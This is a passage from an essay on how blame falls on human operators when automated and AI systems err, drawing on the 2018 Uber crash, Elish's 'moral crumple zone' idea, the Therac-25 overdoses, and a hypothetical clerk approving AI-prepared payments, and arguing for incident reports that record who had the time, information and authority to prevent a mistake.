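In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. But video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver.

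Elish argues that "human error" usually means the operator's error, and rarely that of the designers or managers who decided what the operator could see and do. She doesn't claim that these operators did nothing wrong. She chose cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens, and she is writing about public blame rather than legal liability.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s when technicians typed certain commands quickly. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident makes headlines at once and the operator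 could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or power to fix it.

Few office mistakes make headlines, but the rest of the description fits some office jobs, including those of the bank staff who had to explain loan refusals they couldn't reverse. Suppose an accounts clerk approves hundreds of payments a day that an AI agent has prepared, and she has no time to do anything but approve them. A large payment then goes to the wrong supplier, and she is recorded as the person who approved it. If the drone study applies here, she will feel less responsible than someone with a real choice. Her colleagues, however, will hold her more responsible than they would if a person had prepared the payment, if the findings of the bank studies also apply.

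People can blame a worker for an AI's mistake without seeing a mind in the AI. In Elish's cases the machines looked like reliable equipment, which is partly why the operators looked guilty. An employer that removed the name and friendly manner from its AI agent might stop staff from blaming the agent, but this would not protect the clerk from blame.

### Why nobody can discipline an AI system

A firm can warn an employee, withhold a bonus or dismiss them. These penalties work because the employee has something to lose and can change their behaviour to avoid losing it. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose. The firm can restrict what it may do or stop using it, and the developer can retrain it, but these are repairs rather than penalties, and somebody has to decide to make them.

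A customer whom a bank has wrongly refused a loan can sue the bank, and possibly the company that supplied the software, but not the AI system, which isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. An employee can be sued, although the employer usually ends up paying.

AI is a convenient target for blame. Joo points out that anyone who blames a person risks wronging someone innocent. Blaming software carries no such risk, and the software won't defend itself. But Dawtry and Callan note that blaming an unfeeling machine can't avenge the harm or deter future harm.

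An incident report can still name the AI as the part that failed, as long as it also records who could have prevented the mistake and whether that person had the time, information and authority to do so. Nyilasy and colleagues similarly recommend that firms document who may override an AI system and which of its recommendations are mandatory. If the report showed that the clerk had four seconds for each payment and no way to hold one, the firm would have to ask who designed her job.
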